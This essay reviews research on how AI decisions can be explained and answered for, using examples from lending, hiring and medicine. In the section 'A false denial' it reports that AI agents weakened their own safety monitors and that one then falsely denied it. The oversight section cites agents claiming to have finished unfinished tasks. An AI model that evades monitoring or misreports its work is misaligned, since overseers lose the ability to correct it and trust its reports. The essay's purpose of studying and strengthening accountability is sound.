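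The two judges each scored 3,389 defences and found a failure on at least one criterion in 18.2% of their assessments. Seven models had failure rates between 1% and 12.8%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 54.8% of cases and Llama 3.3 in 50.6%. Irrelevant answers were very rare. When a defence failed, it was usually because its claims didn't adequately support the verdict. Weak defences were about as long as strong ones but contained more hedging. The judges found that the model had contradicted or abandoned its original argument in only 2.1% of assessments.

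The two judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed, and people settled the disagreements. Agreement would be high even by chance because most defences passed. Two judges who each failed 18% of them at random would agree about 70% of the time. Both judges were also among the nine models, although this didn't obviously help them. GPT-5.4 had the fewest failures and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most.

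The justifications often differed from the reasoning that preceded them. Among the eight models whose reasoning the researchers could examine, at least in summary, the type of argument changed in 20% to 42% of dilemmas, depending on the model. Arguments from consequences rose from about 8% of the reasoning to 16% of the justifications. The models also defended their reasoning slightly better than their justifications, by at most about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that gap may come from the test itself, since models saw both texts when defending their reasoning but only one when defending their justifications. The change in argument type is more worrying for an affected person, because she may spend her effort refuting an argument that played little part in the model's reasoning.

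These results show that many models can keep up a defence under questioning, but not that they give way when they should. A model that qualified its position after an objection tended to lose marks, and the scoring could not distinguish justified concessions from unjustified ones. Henselmans and colleagues recognise that conceding a point is often right when the other party has something at stake, and they call for tests in which models have a role and responsibilities. One such test could present a model that handles loan complaints with a mixture of good and bad objections, and count how often it reversed the decisions it should have reversed.

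### Reasons that change with the settings

A person who gives a reason is usually expected to stand by it. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily others can change the reasons a model gives. The researchers took three small open models and trained one copy of each on rules of thumb about fairness and another on self-interested rules that contradicted them. They then gave the models 100 dilemmas. In one type, an AI system working in personnel finds that an unqualified candidate got a job through favouritism, and must either process the decision silently or leak this to the person who lost out.

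Two researchers classified 180 explanations from each model without knowing which version had produced them. The original LLaMA model mostly cited safety rules or moral principles (40% each). After training on the self-interested rules, 85% of its explanations appealed to self-interest, such as protecting a reputation. But when the system prompt (the standing instructions a deployer gives a model) called for honesty and fairness, all of the retrained model's explanations cited moral principles. The opposite prompt made 85% of the original model's explanations self-interested without any retraining.

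Each of these percentages comes from only about 20 explanations, but the shifts are too large to be due to chance. They varied between models. About 70% of the retrained Qwen model's explanations still cited moral principles, and Pixtral's were often incoherent. The researchers deliberately changed the models, so the experiment is not evidence that models change their reasons without intervention.

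The self-interested explanations were often coherent. In a separate test, 63.4% of the retrained LLaMA's responses were wrong by the reference norm but internally consistent, compared with 8.3% for the original. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a coherent account of a bad decision is harder to contest than a muddled one, where people can at least tell that something is wrong.

Under Brandom's idea of commitment, a credit manager who says on Monday that she never counts illness against anyone, then counts it against an applicant on Tuesday, should explain the inconsistency. If the lender edits a chatbot's prompt on Monday night and the chatbot's reasons change, whoever edited the prompt should explain the change. Nguyen and colleagues treat a model as a "proxy actor" for a similar purpose. They study its explanations as evidence about the choices of the people who trained and configured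 it, without claiming that it is a moral agent.

### A false denial

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that there were two agents and that the monitoring systems were built to catch them misbehaving.

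Kropf thinks we can rule out conscious deception by care robots, partly because of their technical limits. A false denial doesn't prove him wrong, because the agent may have produced a plausible reply without checking any record of what it had done. But whatever caused the reply, it fails even his minimal test of sincerity because it did not reflect what had guided the agent's actions.

We can't tell from one case how often this happens, but the case illustrates why an agent's own account is not enough. People need evidence from another source to discover that a denial is false, and here the agents had interfered with one of the systems that could provide it.

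### Agents that give and demand accounts

In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) propose building agents that can take part in accountability themselves. These agents would give an account when asked and could also demand accounts from other agents. As in Bovens's forums, the process moves from information to questions to a judgment. The judgment may lead to a penalty, but also to compensation, a correction or a change in the rules.

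Their main example is an imaginary earthquake. A robot carrying supplies takes a detour to make way for a rescue robot, meets an obstacle that isn't on its map, and arrives hours late. Injured people get worse in the meantime. The human operator asks why the robot didn't request a new aerial map. It replies that its rules allow this only for high-priority missions with a map at least a day old, and that its map was two hours old. The operator lowers the minimum map age to one hour and sends a drone with the supplies.

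The operator also orders more frequent mapping and postpones the drones' maintenance to make time for it. Several drones then break down. The operator's supervisor demands an account of the decision and finds that the operator never consulted a technician.

The robot's answer is better than most explanations of AI decisions because it identifies the rule it followed and the facts that triggered it. The operator can see at once what to change. But the robot can't explain why a day was a sensible limit, and it isn't answerable for the new limit. An agent built on a large neural network might not have an explicit rule to cite.

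To give an account, an agent has to keep the right records. Cranefield and Oren suggest recording the situation at each decision, the options the agent considered, its reasons for choosing one, and the result. They present this as a research agenda with many open problems. Designers would have to decide how much an agent should record, when bad luck excuses a failure, and how to stop each inquiry from adding another layer of bureaucracy. OpenAI's case suggests that agents should also be unable to alter the records others use to check them.

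In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) puts more weight on sanctions. His model is the Magna Carta of 1215, which let 25 barons demand redress from the king of England and use force if he refused. Like Bovens, Kun thinks accountability requires a forum that can impose consequences. But he sees the purpose of those consequences as improving future behaviour, so his diagram of the process ends with an update to the AI system.

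In Kun's account, the party that answers is usually a person or company responsible for the system. One of his examples is a secret program that the Houston school district used to rate teachers and help decide whom to dismiss. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the program produced its ratings. The teachers won in court about a decade after its introduction, and the district stopped using it. In a more successful case, the hiring company pymetrics helped outside auditors examine its code for discrimination. The company had 30 days to fix any problems before the auditors published their findings, and it passed the audit.

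A chatbot that discussed the ratings with every teacher in Houston would have changed little, because without access to the program's workings it could have told them no more than the district could. The teachers needed a court that could make the district stop using the ratings.

### Who gets the blame?

An AI system that talks as if it were answerable may draw attention away from the people behind it. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that blame is a response to someone's reasons for acting. If a system appears to give its reasons, people may see it as acting intentionally and blame it, and therefore pay less attention to its developers. Earlier studies found that people blame AI systems for bail decisions about as much as they blame human judges.

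Lima and colleagues also worry that explanations could shift responsibility to affected people. Showing the refused woman what would have got her the loan, as a counterfactual does, can make it seem that she controlled the outcome. Developers could exploit both effects to avoid responsibility. The researchers therefore recommend models that people can read directly, and explanations that don't present the system as an agent.

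Lima and colleagues did not test whether explanations change whom people blame, so this warning is based on related research. An explanation that draws attention to human choices could even have the opposite effect. The woman might blame the chatbot if the letter begins "I have assessed your application", but she would know to complain to the credit department if it begins "Our credit department refuses everyone who scores 65 or less". Researchers could test this by sending the two versions to different people and asking who was responsible for the refusal.

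The warning is compatible with the argument about Tesber. Blaming the taxi doesn't logically require anyone to blame its owner less, because both can be at fault. Lima and colleagues are concerned with what people do when they can blame a talking machine.

### What better models could and couldn't change

Some of the obstacles that keep an AI system from answering for its decisions are technical, and better models could reduce them. Others depend on the system's position in an institution.

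| What answering involves | Could a better model supply it? | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A true account of what happened | To a large extent | Records that the model can't alter |
| Reasons that stay consistent | To a large extent | Who can change its training and prompt |
| Giving way to good objections and resisting bad ones | Probably | Authority to reverse the decision |
| Owing the affected person a reply | No | Who made the decision, and what they had an obligation to prevent |
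| Bearing consequences | Only in the sense of changing its behaviour | Someone with the power to impose them, and a party with something to lose |

The last row depends on the purpose of consequences. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals it is accountable for, to avoid sanctions. If improving behaviour is all that matters, retraining a chatbot after a bad refusal could work as well as disciplining an employee. For people who think a wrongdoer should suffer or feel remorse, retraining is no substitute unless the chatbot can do either.

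Even on the practical view, the consequences have to fall on whoever can fix the problem. If the lender never pays anyone to check disputed entries, retraining the chatbot won't get them checked. Some scholars have proposed giving AI systems legal personhood so that the systems could be liable. But a lender could then set up a chatbot with very little money and leave people to bring their claims against it instead of the lender, which is why critics warn that such systems would serve as liability shields.

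The lender can also give the chatbot authority to reverse decisions, such as its refusal of the woman who was in hospital. She could then persuade the chatbot to change the decision, which may be what matters most to her. Suppose the chatbot also tells her that the lender will stop counting payments people miss while in hospital. The next week, the lender switches the chatbot off and refuses another applicant because she missed payments while in hospital. The chatbot has not broken a promise, because it was never able to keep one. If the promise bound anybody, it bound the lender, and the new applicant has to complain to the people who work there.

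## Which people can answer for an AI decision, and what do they need?

A refused applicant who complains to a lender may hear from each person there that somebody else made the decision. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that with machines that learn, there may be nobody to hold responsible. *Find the Gap* (Vallor and Vierkant, 2024) summarises his argument. A learning system performs better because it adapts, but its makers and operators can't fully predict how it will adapt, even when it works as intended. It would be wrong to hold people morally responsible for a harm they could not have foreseen or prevented, and the machine can't be responsible either. Yet leaving nobody responsible offends our sense of justice. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

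Critics reply that somebody chose to use an unpredictable machine. Those who think the gap is real answer that avoiding such machines would mean losing systems that are safer overall. The critics' reply is more convincing about who must answer than about whom to blame. A lender's managers may be unable to foresee a particular wrong refusal, but they know that some refusals will be wrong. Nothing unpredictable happened in the case of the woman who missed a payment while in hospital, because somebody had decided that missed payments count whatever the cause. The harder problem is deciding who should answer her and making sure that person can.

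### What the affected person is owed

In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2019) gives two reasons why people who use AI should be able to explain its decisions. The first draws on Aristotle's view that people are responsible for an act only if they did it voluntarily and knew what they were doing, which includes knowing their instrument. A banker who refuses credit on the advice of a system she doesn't understand lacks this knowledge. The second is that responsibility is a relation between the person who acts and the person affected, who can rightfully demand reasons, so the banker also fails the applicant if she can't explain the refusal.

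If explanations are for the applicant, an explanation method is useful only so far as it helps somebody answer her. The banker has to pick out what this applicant wants and needs to know, but doesn't have to list every cause of the refusal. Coeckelbergh recommends asking the people affected what they want and need to know. He also wants organisations to keep records of who did what and when, because many people handle a piece of software and it may be used in ways its developers never imagined. Some decisions, such as those in high-frequency trading, happen too fast for anyone to give reasons in time. Coeckelbergh thinks society should consider whether to allow so much automation there.

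This explains well why the woman deserves an answer, but not who at the lender should give it. Coeckelbergh accepts that responsibility is hard to divide in practice when many people contribute to a decision.

### Does the decision-maker need the system's reasons?

Baum and colleagues pick the person who makes the final decision as the one to answer for it. In their hiring example, this is Herbert, a personnel manager who receives the system's recommendation about an applicant named April. They think the system's developers and buyers are often poor choices. So many people contributed that it is hard to single anyone out, and perhaps none of them could have foreseen a particular error. The system may also be the best anyone could have built and still treat a few applicants unfairly.

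Baum and colleagues want April to have somebody she can fairly blame, as well as somebody she can question. Herbert will take more care if he can expect blame. They also think April's position differs from that of a person harmed by a natural disaster, because people set up and used the system that wronged her. Their argument that Herbert needs an explanation runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an act under a certain description only if she is in a position to know that the description fits. Somebody who turns on a light and electrocutes a neighbour, through a fault that nobody could have foreseen, is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution.
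2. Herbert rejects April because the system recommends it. The system is biased against Black women, but it has an accreditation, so he reasonably trusts it. He knows that he is rejecting April, but he is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her.
3. An explanation could change this. If it lists April's university, hobbies and postcode as decisive, Herbert may notice that the university is historically Black and the neighbourhood mostly Black. He can then check how the system rates similar candidates.
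4. Herbert therefore often needs an explanation to be responsible for the discrimination.

A second argument concerns cases where Herbert and the system disagree. Suppose Herbert has good but not conclusive reasons for putting April among his top three candidates, and the system leaves her out. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. If Herbert can't tell which, his choice will be arbitrary whether or not he follows the system. He therefore can't use the system's advice responsibly when it differs from his own judgment, and it is pointless when it matches what he would have done without it. Baum and colleagues accept that a track record sometimes helps, but Herbert and the system may have equally good ones, and it is hard to establish which of them is better at finding the best applicant.

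They also want the explanation to state what role each fact played. Suppose April got into Yale after her mother bribed the university, and Herbert learns from a counterfactual that the system would have recommended her without the bribe. He still doesn't know whether the system counted the bribe against her or only stopped counting her degree in her favour, and he might agree with only one of these.

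The philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio is more sceptical, calling explainability "neither a sufficient nor a necessary condition" for dealing with responsibility gaps (quoted in Kozlovski 2025, *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*). He helped to develop the theory of meaningful human control, which requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons. It also requires at least one person who understands what the system can do and appreciates their own responsibility for it.

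He is clearly right that explanations are not sufficient. Herbert might have no time to read the explanation or no authority to depart from the ranking, and doctors with explanations still follow wrong advice. Kozlovski adds that reasons sometimes don't settle a choice. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may know all the relevant reasons and find that neither career is better, but that they are not equally good either. If two applicants compare like this, Herbert can't work out whom to hire even from a perfect account of the system's reasons. He will have to commit to one of them, and the most he can truthfully tell the other is that both were acceptable choices.

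Whether explanations are necessary depends on what Herbert has to be responsible for. Baum and colleagues say explanations are only one good way to secure responsibility, so they disagree with Santoni de Sio less than it first appears. Their argument is plausible for blame, because people are normally excused for ignorance that isn't their fault. It is less convincing for answerability. Kozlovski thinks that without an explanation Herbert becomes a messenger who can't answer for the discrimination. But April can still ask him why he relied on a ranking he couldn't check. He can then interview her, or look up how long similar employees stayed. If he finds no good reason to reject her, he can withdraw the rejection without learning what produced the recommendation.

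Choosing Herbert also puts him at risk. His company could give him explanations he has no time to study, then blame him when the system turns out to be biased. Kozlovski makes a related point about the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. Designating the safety driver as responsible would not have been enough, because the responsible person also needs suitable training and a system designed so that she can act in time.

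### Knowledge, vulnerability and power

Vallor and Vierkant argue that gaps in knowledge and control can't be what is special about AI, because humans have them too and still hold one another responsible. People often don't know why they acted as they did, and the reasons they give can be inventions. Psychologists have found that hunger, tiredness and unconscious stereotypes influence choices, although Vallor and Vierkant acknowledge disputes about how well these findings hold up.

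Vallor and Vierkant compare two wrong diagnoses that each leave a patient permanently disabled. In the first, a doctor makes the mistake and can't say why, even in hindsight. She still has to answer for it, and she faces the patient's distress and possible damage to her career. In the second, an AI system makes the mistake after the patient uploads test results. A medical professional checks samples of the system's output, as part of a team with engineers and data scientists. None of them has met the patient, and it is unclear which of them owes the patient an answer. But if the medical professional had invented and built the system and deployed it alone, she would clearly have to answer for the mistake, although she would know no more about why it happened.

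Vallor and Vierkant conclude that the second case lacks a person who is vulnerable to the patient's reaction. On their view, responsibility is a skill that people have to keep up, rather than a fixed trait. People learn it partly because they are affected by the anger and hurt of those they harm. Organisations weaken this effect when they divide a decision among many people. Large corporations did so long before AI, but Vallor and Vierkant expect automation to weaken it further.

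The comparison is good evidence that ignorance alone doesn't release anyone from answering. It is weaker evidence for the importance of vulnerability, because the lone inventor also chose to release the system and can repair or withdraw it. Another of Vallor and Vierkant's examples suggests that the power to fix the problem is at least as important. A stranded passenger complains to an airline desk agent who has nobody to call and can't change the booking. They describe the agent as "no more than an organic display screen". The agent is fully exposed to the passenger's anger but can do nothing about its cause, which they consider a moral injury to the agent too. A lender would make the same mistake as the airline if it had a sympathetic but powerless person take applicants' calls.

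### Volunteering to answer

If nobody clearly has to answer for an AI decision, perhaps somebody can volunteer. Kiener argues that people can make themselves answerable for harm caused by AI by declaring that they are, much as people create an obligation by making a promise. The volunteer then owes the victims an explanation, and perhaps an apology and steps to prevent a repetition. People can volunteer even after the harm has happened, but they must have been involved in developing or using the system, because a stranger's declaration would mean little to the victims and might insult them. They can't make themselves blameworthy in the same way, since blame requires fault.

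One objection to such declarations is that a chief executive can easily announce that he takes full responsibility and then do nothing. Kiener can reply that the announcement gives the victims a specific complaint against the executive, as a broken promise would. This helps them only if somebody can make him keep his word. Vallor and Vierkant also object that the proposal does not fully address why it matters who the responsible person is.

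Relying on a volunteer may also be unfair to that person. A lender could press a junior employee to answer for refusals she had no part in designing and no power to reverse. Kiener suggests that organisations could make answerability a condition of certain jobs, which would ensure that somebody has the duty but make it harder to decline. He considers this acceptable because answering is a much lighter burden than accepting blame. That is reasonable for a manager who can change decisions, but less so for a clerk who has to face hundreds of angry applicants. A job that includes the duty should therefore also include the authority and time to carry it out.

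### A go-between for complaints

Vallor and Vierkant were part of Making Systems Answer, a project that combined philosophy, law, cognitive science and computer science. The University of Edinburgh describes its aim as helping organisations to provide answers for what their AI systems do. In 2025 the team published its recommendations in a handbook of the same name for organisations that use AI in their decisions. The team hopes industry and government will adopt them, but notes that such ideas can be hard to put into everyday use on a large scale.

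In *Answerability by Design in Sociotechnical Systems*, Keküllüoğlu, Hatherall and colleagues (2023) start from the idea that people need different answers in different situations. A patient given a wrong diagnosis may want something quite different from someone wrongly refused a mortgage. To identify these differences, the researchers held exploratory conversations, interviews and focus groups about health, finance and government. They also cite earlier research by Lyons and colleagues, who found that people value being able to challenge automated decisions and supply new information.

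The team also designed a "mediator agent", a chatbot that passes questions and answers between an organisation and the people its decisions affect. The conversation has up to three stages:

- **Explanation.** The chatbot gives the reasons for the decision, and the person can correct them. If it has no answer, it looks up who in the organisation has the relevant role and asks them.
- **Action update.** The person asks for a different decision. She and the organisation's representatives settle whether to change it, and the chatbot only helps them communicate.
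- **Remedy.** The organisation may offer money, a promise to change the algorithm, or both.

Keküllüoğlu and colleagues demonstrate the design with the real case of Kathryn, who has endometriosis. A hospital stopped her opioid medication because an automated system gave her a high addiction risk score, which wrongly included opioids prescribed for her pets. The hospital had bought the system from a company, which got its data from pharmacies and other sources, so it was unclear who should answer her. In the demonstration, Kathryn tells the chatbot that the prescription record is wrong, and it connects her to a staff member. The hospital checks the record, restarts the treatment and offers a remedy, which she accepts.

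The researchers wrote this conversation themselves, so it shows how the parts fit together but not how a real hospital would respond. The design also lets an organisation decide that changing a decision is too costly, and it sets no deadlines, which matter to a patient in pain. The list of roles may be its most useful feature, because filling it in requires an organisation to decide who will answer before anybody complains.

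### Stating an agent's instructions as reasons

Keeping a person in charge is harder when an AI agent takes many small actions without asking. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes the head of a hypothetical research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Approving every reply would save her no time, but if she only reviewed overall patterns afterwards, she might notice harm too late. Over a week the agent declines many meetings, each for a sensible reason, but most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision. She would never have accepted this pattern, but she could not have seen it from any single decision.

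One proposal is for the person who answers for an AI agent to write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. The agenda covers what the agent should pursue, what it may not do, which considerations it should weigh and when it must hand a matter back to that person. The person later compares the agent's records with the agenda and revises the agenda.

The agenda must consist of reasons, which can outweigh one another and have exceptions. "Decline meetings requested at short notice" is a rule, and an agent that follows it will turn students away. If she instead writes that short notice is a reason to decline because it disrupts other work, and that students depend on her supervision, the agent has grounds for an exception. She can also defend those reasons if a student complains. She should mark the points she is undecided about so that others can see which parts of the agenda are provisional.

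On this account, she owes the student an answer even if she did nothing wrong, as in Kiener's strict moral answerability. If she wrote a poor agenda or never checked the records, she may also deserve blame. If the agenda was sound and the software didn't follow it, the provider has to answer. Both can owe a full answer for the same harm, because one party's duty does not reduce the other's.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues warn that overseeing an AI agent can turn into "oversight theatre", in which people produce agendas and inspection records without changing what the agent does. They also cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished, so the person overseeing an agent can't rely on its own reports. If current technology can't meet their requirements for a high-risk agent, they think organisations should wait before using that agent.

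Their account is philosophical, and they leave aside cases where an institution is in charge rather than one person, so a lender would have to adapt it by naming particular people. But the lender could already state its policy in this form: a missed payment counts against an applicant because it suggests she will struggle to repay, and it counts for less if illness caused it and her income has recovered. Staff who read this would know the hospital case needs a closer look.

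### The hospital objection as a procedure

Suppose the woman needs the loan to buy a car for a job that starts in five weeks. European law may entitle her to a human review, but somebody still has to organise it. The illustrative deadlines below would give her a decision, and time for one appeal, before the job starts.

| Task | Who does it | Records | Authority | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
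| Receive the objection | A complaints officer named in the refusal letter | The objection in the woman's own words | Pass it to the right people, but not reject it | 2 days |
| Reconsider the refusal | A credit manager | The application, the scoring table and threshold used that day, the source of the payment entry, and her new evidence | Approve the loan despite the score | 14 days from the objection |
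| Hear an appeal | A senior manager outside the credit department | The same file and the credit manager's written reasons | Overrule the credit manager | 14 days from the appeal |
| Reconsider the rule | The head of credit policy | Similar refusals and complaints, and repayment figures | Change the rule and reopen earlier refusals | 3 months |

The complaints officer first has to separate the woman's two objections. The credit manager can immediately deal with her evidence that she will repay. Her objection that it is unfair to penalise people for having been ill also has to go to the head of credit policy.

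The credit manager can see from the file that the woman would have got the loan without the missed payment. If the lender used a large network instead of a table, the manager would need test results to establish this. The manager then weighs the hospital letter and the payslips, or the payslips alone if privacy law keeps her from using the letter. She either approves the loan or explains why she still expects the woman to have trouble repaying. Replying only that the score was 50 doesn't address the objection.

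Approving this loan would not change the rule. The head of credit policy should notice that an applicant with a high income and a missed payment scores 70 and still gets a loan, so under this table only people with low incomes can be refused a loan because they missed a payment while in hospital. The lender may have a good reason for this, for example if people with low incomes have less money to fall back on, but somebody has to state and defend it. Repayment figures may not settle whether the reason is good, because they leave out the people the lender refused.

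### How it can go wrong

The simplest failure is a reviewer who only repeats the AI's score. A loan applicant writes about her stay in hospital, and the reply states that a member of staff has reviewed her application and confirmed the result. The reviewer may have no authority to change it, only four minutes for each file, or a manager who criticises every exception. The lender could test for this by mixing in refusals it already knows were wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch. This would be a better test than the rate of reversals, which may be low because most of the refusals are right.

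A complaint can also fail before it reaches a reviewer. If the only option on the form is "my information is incorrect", the complaints officer will check the payment record, find that it is correct and close the case. If the lender has changed its scoring table since the refusal without keeping the old one, nobody can reconstruct the decision they are supposed to defend.

Exceptions can hide a bad rule. The credit manager may approve every applicant who sends her a hospital letter, while the head of credit policy never hears about them. Applicants in the same position who don't complain will still go without loans, and there may be many of them if borrowers appeal as rarely as American patients appeal health insurance denials.

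The lender can also use the named person as a scapegoat. Suppose the credit manager asks twice for a change to the rule and the head of credit policy ignores her. When a newspaper reports on the loan refusals, the lender dismisses her and announces that it has dealt with the problem. If her requests are on file, applicants can ask the head of credit policy why he didn't act on them.
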